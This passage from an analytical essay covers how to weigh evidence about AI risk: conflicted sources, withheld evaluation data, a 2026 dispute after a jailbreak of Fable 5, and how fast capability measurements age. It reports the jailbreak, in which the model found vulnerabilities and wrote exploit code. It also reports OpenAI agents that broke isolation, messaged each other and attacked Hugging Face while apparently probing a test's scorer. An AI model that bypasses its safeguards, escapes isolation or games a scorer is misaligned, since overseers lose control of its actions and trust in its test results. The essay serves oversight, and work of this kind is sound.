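The record of an employee's account needs the same entries. If an engineer claims that her company skipped a safety test, readers need to know whether she was responsible for the test or heard about it from someone else. They also need to know whether she has a document to support the claim, whether a contract limits what she can disclose, and whether she owns shares in the company or has a dispute with it. A dispute doesn't make her account false, since it may have started because the company ignored her warning.

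### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A full record of a test that asks a model about chemical weapons would contain the questions and the model's answers, which might help someone make a weapon. A full record of the Mythos test would list the security flaws in classified systems. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them.

Most fields in an evaluation record are safe to publish. Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions about making nerve agents. The developer can report that the model answered 140 correctly, while professional chemists averaged 110 and chemistry students 60. It can also report the model version, the safeguards, the number of runs and the scoring rule, and publish a similarly difficult question about a harmless chemical. Readers could then judge much of the test without seeing anything dangerous, though they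 would have to trust the developer that the secret questions were relevant and the answers were marked correctly.

The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short code that a program calculates from the file. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing even one character of the file would almost certainly produce a different code. An inspector who receives the record a year later can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the file since the developer published the code. A record that was false from the start would also pass, because the check detects only later changes.

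How long to withhold evidence depends on the danger. The details of a software flaw are much safer to publish once the company has fixed it and customers have installed the fix. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, according to IBTimes UK. A developer could announce such a number immediately and release the details later. No similar fix exists for a working nerve agent recipe, so it may have to stay secret indefinitely.

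As with secret intelligence, someone outside should inspect what the public can't see. Several developers already share more details with selected organisations, including national AI safety institutes, according to the follow-up paper on STREAM. Restricting the details in this way protects the dangerous material, but it also means fewer experts might notice a mistake. The public record should therefore name the inspectors, list what they saw, and state whether they may publish a disagreement.

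METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that last entry matters. OpenAI gave METR information about internal incidents and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it understood this review to be a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

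For the Mythos test, the Senate intelligence committee would be a suitable inspector. Its members can see secret material, and its vice-chairman made the claim. The committee could ask the NSA for the test report and publish how many systems the testers included, how many Mythos entered, and how much help it had. The NSA might reasonably want to repair the flaws before releasing those numbers, but an attacker could not learn from them where the flaws were.

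## Interested sources and outside checks in AI risk assessment

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol, and such ties are common in AI testing. Developers test their own models, decide which outsiders may test them, and gain or lose money depending on the results. Even government testers may come to depend on developers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offered American officials early access to its models, computing power for tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. This support will probably improve the tests, but testers who rely on a company for it are less free to displease that company.

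A source's interests can push its claims towards alarm or reassurance. A developer that calls its model dangerously capable may attract investors, or encourage rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recall in *The week that changed AI* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to encourage such rules. Once the same developer wants to sell the model, it has a good reason to call the model safe. Officials have interests too, since they take the blame if they ignore a warning that proves true.

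As with pressure on analysts, a claim that serves its source's interests deserves less weight, but this does not show that the claim is false. Claims that go against the source's interests keep their value. A source's interests matter least when anyone can repeat the test behind the claim.

A developer can also mislead without reporting anything false. Suppose a safe model passes a certain kind of safety test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, so a single pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model. If the developer runs ten independent tests of this kind and publishes only one pass, that result is much weaker evidence. A dangerous model will pass at least one of the ten 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the published pass is only 1.1 times as likely from a safe model. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reader needs the developer's list of planned tests or an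 outsider who has seen all ten results.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

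Accounts differ on how that conversation came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources on Amazon's side said Jassy mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Bessent. Jassy reportedly added that he was worried about other companies' models as well. But Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. If Amazon volunteered the warning, it presumably thought the matter serious, but that inference is weaker if it was answering a question.

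Accounts of the next day also differ by source. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), published by Axios, cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. The Decoder retold this account but started the 90 minutes after the written order, which would make the order itself an ultimatum.

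That order, a letter from the Commerce Department, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. The company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

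Nearly everyone who commented on the danger had something at stake:

| Party | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Users can get around Fable 5's safeguards | It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, was an early Mythos user, and has cloud customers whom hackers could attack |
| The administration | The bypass threatens national security | It was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and would have been blamed for an attack |
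| Anthropic | The bypass is narrow and gives attackers nothing new | It was losing sales and had filed to list its shares, at a valuation of $965 billion |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, which makes its finding that the bypass worked more credible. Anthropic never denied that finding, but the two sides disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Amazon's willingness to harm its own investment is weaker evidence on that question.

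### The government's case

The government had a better case than its letter suggested. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was fit for the public only because of its safeguards. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the fact that Amazon had found only minor flaws mattered little, because a skilled attacker might do much more with the same bypass.

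Officials also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's assurances. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that the company had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Sacks claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). Sacks's post, which Tom's Hardware reproduced in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), was the most detailed public defence of the order, but it was second-hand. He said at the start that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true.

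At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Nobody has named them or established whether they had tested the model themselves or only heard about Amazon's result, so their calls may not independently confirm it. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass.

Anthropic's side also leaves unclear whether the government approved the release. On 13 June a source close to the company said that the government had known about the release and had not objected. Two days later Axios reported that Anthropic claimed "explicit approval". Officials who did not object may not have approved the release, and only the correspondence could show whether they did.

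A short pause was defensible on this evidence. If the bypass had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, each extra day that Fable 5 stayed online could have led to serious damage, whereas a few days without it mostly lost Anthropic money and inconvenienced its customers. The need for speed doesn't explain why officials gave the company no written evidence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because officials had used powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems.

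### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. By 30 June it had found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

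Anthropic chose the models, ran the comparison and had a strong interest in the result. Its post omits the prompts, the number of attempts, and whether the testers told the models where to look, which would make a known flaw much easier to find. But customers can buy access to these models, so Amazon could have exposed a false result within hours. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the result, though it could still have chosen flattering conditions.

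The comparison also covers only what Amazon demonstrated. Weaker models' success on easy tasks can't show how well the bypass would work on hard ones. Anthropic stated that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but published no test of this.

Anthropic's first statement had also been incomplete. It described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The company had only a few hours to write the statement and may have thought the code trivial, but the omission was in its favour.

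Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was the one outsider who read Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She knows the field, but Anthropic chose her to see the report, and the public can't tell whether Anthropic also showed it to anyone who disagreed. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether the expert read the report correctly.

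### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. (Corsummit (2026), a website, had announced its return on 18 June, complete with invented-sounding nationality checks, while the two sides were still negotiating.)

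Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming work more often. The 99% figure became "nearly all known exploits" in a subheading of Jacobs's article, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, although it covers only one technique.

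The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old ones too, their finding would deserve a lot of weight, because it was awkward for their own department, which had just ordered the model off the market over a gap in those safeguards. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of the finding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as the Miami Herald reported, but his announcement contained no test results.

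The restoration doesn't settle who was right in June. The government could argue that its order produced a fix and a promise of closer cooperation, while Anthropic could argue that officials had looked at the evidence and found little in it. Both sides also wanted the dispute to end. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's share listing.

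Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are helping Anthropic draft its severity scale for jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, and another is how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but companies that sell AI models are writing a scale that governments may use to judge them. The first criterion would also have favoured Anthropic in June. As widely available models improve, a bypass that unlocks the same dangerous ability will score lower on it each year, even if the harm it can do stays the same.

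### The suspicion of Chinese access

On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported a second reason for the order in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A "person familiar with the matter" told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He wrote that it was unclear which group this was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the subject in their talks about the bypass.

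The claim changed quickly as others repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) kept the attribution to a single source and added "if confirmed". Financial Express, citing the same report, wrote that the group might have used the bypass that Amazon found, which Albergotti had not claimed. Tom's Hardware put Sacks's account and the Chinese group into one headline but correctly credited the claim about the group to Semafor, Albergotti's outlet. AI Catalog, citing Tom's Hardware, then attributed both to Sacks, so a suspicion from an anonymous source was now credited to a named official.

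Later reports suggest a less dramatic explanation. The White House told Axios that Anthropic had given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, and that officials had threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks earlier. The Washington Post described the entity as a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The company named in other reports has said there is "no basis" for this suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off a global telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked.

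If this was the China-linked group Albergotti described, Anthropic had given it access and then revoked it, and nobody had broken through any safeguards. The episode could still justify stricter control over who receives Mythos, but it wouldn't justify withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. Without the group's name, however, readers can't be sure that the reports describe the same event.

### What officials could have provided in a day

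Directive 206 allows 30 days for adding the sourcing to an urgent assessment, but when a government withdraws a product from hundreds of millions of people, 24 hours would be a fairer limit. In that time officials could have:

- given Anthropic the evidence in writing, with the date of Amazon's tests and the version of the model;
- explained whether the order rested on the bypass, on who had received Mythos, or on both;
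- recorded which of the other five companies had evidence of their own;
- disclosed Amazon's investment and the government's own dispute with Anthropic;
- asked CAISI to repeat Amazon's result and Anthropic's comparison;
- set a date on which the order would lapse unless someone renewed it.

None of this required much delay, since officials had known about Amazon's finding for about a day when they sent the letter.

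CAISI could have started with the question that divided the two sides. It could have taken 20 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and tried them on Fable 5 with the bypass. Even a few successes would have supported the government. Twenty failures would have supported Anthropic, although they would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. A preliminary record might then have read:

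> Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic accepts this result but says weaker models can match it. CAISI has not yet checked that comparison or tested the bypass on harder tasks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and the government is in a legal dispute with the company. Our separate concern about foreign access to Mythos is not a ground for restricting Fable 5. We have low confidence that the bypass adds to the danger. This order lapses on 15 June unless renewed.

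An official could have signed that and still ordered the pause. Anthropic would have known what to fix or dispute, and the public would have known that the government was acting as a precaution.

### The ransomware figure

The interests were obvious in the Fable 5 dispute, but they are easier to miss when a paper carries a university's name. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at MIT. The other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor that one of them had co-founded.

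The paper gives the exact share as 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. One of its tables counts attacks by ten criminal groups that the authors considered "AI-associated", and the 2024 column adds up to 2,811. The total therefore excludes every other ransomware group. Eight of the ten groups carried out the 2,272 attacks, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539.

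So the figure is the share of attacks by the ten selected groups that came from eight of them. It doesn't measure how many attacks used AI. The authors counted every attack by a group as AI-enabled if they believed the group used AI at all. They also listed WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 malware outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For several of them, the authors cited advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, found that none of those advisories mentioned AI. Socket is a vendor too, but anyone can check this finding by reading the advisories.

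In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the number to security professionals as "comprehensive, real-world data". Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, attacked the paper behind the number that autumn. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* also reports the withdrawal. By then, the number had circulated for more than six months.

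Safe Security had an obvious interest in making AI attacks look common, which was a good reason to check the figure but didn't prove it wrong. Adding up the numbers shows that the figure was wrong, and a reviewer could have done this in April.

### Three doubling times, one set of tests

Interested and disinterested sources can also agree because they share data. Three organisations reported in 2026 that the time horizon of leading AI models was doubling about every four months. The forecasting group AI Futures gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Britain's AISI gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

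Figures from a forecaster, a government institute and a developer all derive from METR's measurements. Like copied reports, they count as one measurement, even though the three sources have different interests. If METR's tasks suit AI models better than ordinary work does, all three figures share that error. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so anyone who had used the earlier values needed to correct them too.

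The three groups made their own choices about how to read the data, and such choices affect the estimated doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January before the correction, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 17 with a doubling time of 89 days, 8 with four months, and less than 4 with 196 days. The groups' agreement on four months therefore suggests that several analysts found similar assumptions reasonable.

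That leaves METR's as the only independent measurement of this quantity. AISI separately measures a narrower skill by testing models on its own hacking tasks. Rapid progress in hacking makes rapid progress in general programming more plausible, but it cannot confirm a figure of four months. Confirming that figure would require someone to build a new set of tasks, time skilled people on them, and run the same models.

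### Letting outsiders in

The fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

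There is good independent evidence that the attack happened, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. But the evidence for the number of agents and their motives is in the test logs. An outside investigator can interpret a developer's logs independently but can't easily tell whether they are complete. The three reports all interpret the same logs, so they aren't three independent sources of evidence. They also came six weeks after the attack, and METR called its own investigation "brief".

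Third-party testers already working inside the company could have begun sooner. In September Amodei proposed such "embedded evaluators" and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see all ten safety tests, not just the one that the developer publishes. But they might also grow loyal to the people they work beside, as SIS officers reportedly did to their agents. It would help to give them fixed terms, a right to publish disagreements, and access that the company can't withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

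Safeguards described as "independently tested" can still have gaps, because even good testers miss things. According to Anthropic, the American government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon still found a way around some of them within two days. Anthropic had warned that this was likely, and no tester had found a bypass that worked for a wide range of attacks.

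State legislators have turned to audits, in Illinois through Senate Bill 315 and in California through a registry of auditors. A legal duty can force an unwilling company to admit outside auditors, and a registry lets the public look up who they are. Neither removes the conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the contract. The state could instead assign auditors from the registry and charge developers a common fee.

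The White House accord of 29 September provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dislikes an audit can leave.

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but their superiors may decide what they publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described this as a direction to "cease" publication and cited only the Journal's story. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* then presented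 the instruction as fact, but all of these accounts trace back to the Journal's report. CAISI has not published a report on Fable 5's safeguards, which is consistent with the Journal's story but could also be ordinary caution about security details.

The executive order is public. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, it calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He praised its reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, a subject in which CAISI, as an American agency, has its own interest.

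The order against Fable 5 may also have shut out a foreign tester. IBTimes UK reports that Britain's AISI lost access to the models, which is plausible because Anthropic had suspended them for everyone. AISI apparently could not run the model in the weeks when the two sides most needed a tester independent of both. A future order could exempt named testing bodies, including foreign ones, and require them to report within days.

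## How quickly AI risk evidence goes out of date

A test result for an AI model stays accurate until someone alters the model. But readers usually use it to judge what the best available models can do, and that judgement goes out of date quickly. Suppose a developer reports in January that leading models can't break into a defended network, but a model released in May can. A minister who relies on the January report in June will be misinformed, even though the test was accurate.

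### A maximum age

If a capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. An assessment that can tolerate an error of factor k can therefore rest on evidence no older than:

maximum age = T × log₂(k)

Here log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to grow by a factor of k. With a doubling time of four months and a tolerance of a factor of two, the evidence can be up to four months old. Year-old evidence would be off by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8.

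The answer depends heavily on T. In its January release, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for the time horizon of leading models, depending on where the trend starts. The four-month figure is included for comparison:

| Trend | Doubling time | Maximum age, k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 52 days | 89 days | 177 days | 17 times |
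| Four months | 122 days | 71 days | 122 days | 243 days | 8 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 77 days | 131 days | 262 days | 7 times |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 115 days | 197 days | 393 days | 3.6 times |

Even for the trend since 2023 alone, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so with k = 2 the maximum age of evidence is between three and a half and just over five months. Anyone checking whether an old reassuring result still holds should use the shorter doubling times, because testing again too early usually does little harm.

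The tolerance is easiest to set when there is a known danger threshold. Suppose officials would restrict any model with a time horizon of 24 hours on hacking tasks, and the best model has reached 12. Then k is 2, and at a four-month doubling time they should test again within four months. Once the best model reaches 20 hours, k is only 1.2, and they should test again within about one month. Developers may already be this close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

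Measurement error uses up part of the tolerance. If the score could be too low by a factor of m on the day of the test, the maximum age falls to T × log₂(k/m). METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. With m = 2, the maximum age drops from eight months to four if k = 4, and to zero if k = 2.

A test result's validity period starts on the day of the test, not the day of publication. Capabilities improve in jumps when developers release new models, so a major release should end the period early.

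### Task length and risk

Time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how dangerous the model is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current measurements, explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are well specified, and can be scored by a program. Models did worse on messier tasks, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A four-month doubling time in programming therefore doesn't show how quickly models are improving at the tasks involved in making nerve agents.

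Even within hacking, a model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as likely to succeed. METR assumes that the chance of completing a task follows this curve:

chance = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For a break-in that takes an expert 40 hours, with β = 1:

| Time horizon | Chance of success |
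|---|---|
| 5 hours | 11% |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 67% |

Increasing a model's time horizon eightfold, from 5 to 40 hours, multiplies its chance of success by four and a half, but the next doubling, to 80 hours, raises it by only a third. For a one-hour break-in, a model with a 40-hour horizon already succeeds 98% of the time, so a longer horizon would add little.

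Risk also depends on how many people attempt attacks and how much damage each successful attack does. It could therefore grow faster or more slowly than task length. For example, it could grow faster if a model makes hacking easy and the number of attempts rises. The maximum age is a guide to when to test again, not an estimate of how much the risk has risen since the last test.

### A reassuring trial from 2025

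Reassuring evidence generally goes out of date faster than alarming evidence. If a model could exploit a certain kind of flaw in January, the best models in October presumably can too, although defenders may have fixed the flaw. But if the January model failed, the October models may still succeed.

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology provides reassuring evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers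 that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants got goals but no instructions. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type that researchers commonly use in gene therapy. Together, these tasks model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

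Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

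Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, which left little room to choose a flattering one afterwards.

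The study was published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after its last session. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon of leading models would have grown 2.8 times by then, and about tenfold by October 2026. The 1.42 ratio should not be multiplied by ten, because nobody knows how the help models give in a laboratory grows with their programming skill. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so the ratio could not exceed 1.8 even if everyone with AI succeeded.

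The trial's findings also go out of date at different speeds. AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which newer models may well get right, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that makes far fewer such errors. The findings about manual skill will probably go out of date more slowly. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and improved written advice may do little for someone who needs to see how to handle a pipette. The success rate without AI should stay useful longest, because it depends least on the models.

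Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A developer who cites their trial in late 2026 can fairly claim that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a very large advantage, but can't use it to show that a current model is safe.

This trial took eight weeks to run and six months to publish, so trials like it can hardly meet a four-month limit. A partial remedy is to give new models the questions that participants asked in the DNA task and check whether the answers are now correct. That would take days and show whether one of the main obstacles in the trial still exists, but only another trial could show whether beginners would succeed.

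### Corrections that later users need

Evidence also changes when someone finds a mistake in it. METR discovered that its software penalised steep curves when fitting the relation between task length and success. This made every curve too flat, which raised the estimated 50% time horizons of strong models. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, and a later analysis of its modelling choices reports that the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

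If time horizons double every four months, leading models make up a 20% cut in their measured time horizon in less than six weeks. The same analysis describes larger uncertainties. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

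METR's page of current measurements lists the March correction with its date, so figures taken from there are corrected. The doubling times in the January release predate the correction, but the correction changes them only slightly. Between GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, the time horizon doubled six times. If the true horizon is 20% lower for Opus 4.5 and unchanged for GPT-4o, the horizon doubled 5.7 times, and the doubling time since 2024 is roughly 94 days instead of 89.

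Some corrections invalidate a score without supplying a new one. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and seeing problems in training raises it, so a reader can't correct an old score by a fixed amount. An assessment that relied on such a score needs a different test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the test "Flawed" on 3 September, more than six months after OpenAI's audit.

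A sound test can also become too easy. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It added that warning on 8 May, together with a measurement of Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer's latest model measures 12 hours and that figure doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours in about seven weeks. For models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, repeating the same test no longer updates an assessment, and someone has to write harder tasks first.

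### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

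News reports disagreed about what was months away:

| Source | What is months away |
|---|---|
| The agencies | AI that transforms cyber attack and defence |
| CNN | AI models capable of major attacks that could overwhelm governments' and businesses' defences |
| CyberScoop | Public access to models capable of wreaking havoc |

CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) is more alarming than the original warning, which doesn't mention overwhelmed defences. CyberScoop interpreted the warning as being about who could use such models, since a few developers already had them. None of the three is a forecast that a major attack will happen within months.

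The agencies gave no evidence or likelihood for the forecast and no date for checking it, although they warned in the same document that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Most of their advice, such as installing security updates quickly and replacing unsupported systems, is sound whether or not the forecast is right. But a government that restricted AI models because of the forecast would need to know what the agencies expected to happen, and by when.

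Events since June partly support them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which shows that AI systems can carry out a real attack, though no criminal or hostile state directed this one. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Fable 5 returned to the public in July, but with stronger safeguards, so whether CyberScoop's version has come true depends on how well those safeguards work. None of these events shows attackers using AI to overwhelm a government's defences.

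A version that someone could check might have read:

> By June 2027, publicly available AI models will probably enable people without expert skills to break into networks that now keep them out. We have low confidence in this judgment because the evidence comes mainly from tests on simulated networks. We will review it by 22 October 2026, or sooner if a developer releases a much more capable model.

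The likelihood and confidence ratings here are only examples, and the agencies may have had secret evidence that supported stronger ones. The October review date comes from the four-month limit, and a review then could change the forecast before its deadline.

### What current rules require

The most precise renewal rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model with "systemic risk" on the European market, a developer that has signed the code must assess those risks and explain in a Model Report why it considers them acceptable.

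The developer must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must also review its overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required model testing every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Since February 2026 the policy has required Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's deployed models and weigh their abilities against the company's safeguards. Under version 3.0 these reports were due every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

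The table shows how far the time horizon of leading models would grow between one report and the next:

| Interval | Where it applies | Growth if T = 88.6 days | T = 4 months | T = 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's tests until October 2024, shortest gap between Risk Reports | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | EU Model Reports, longest gap between Risk Reports | 4.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
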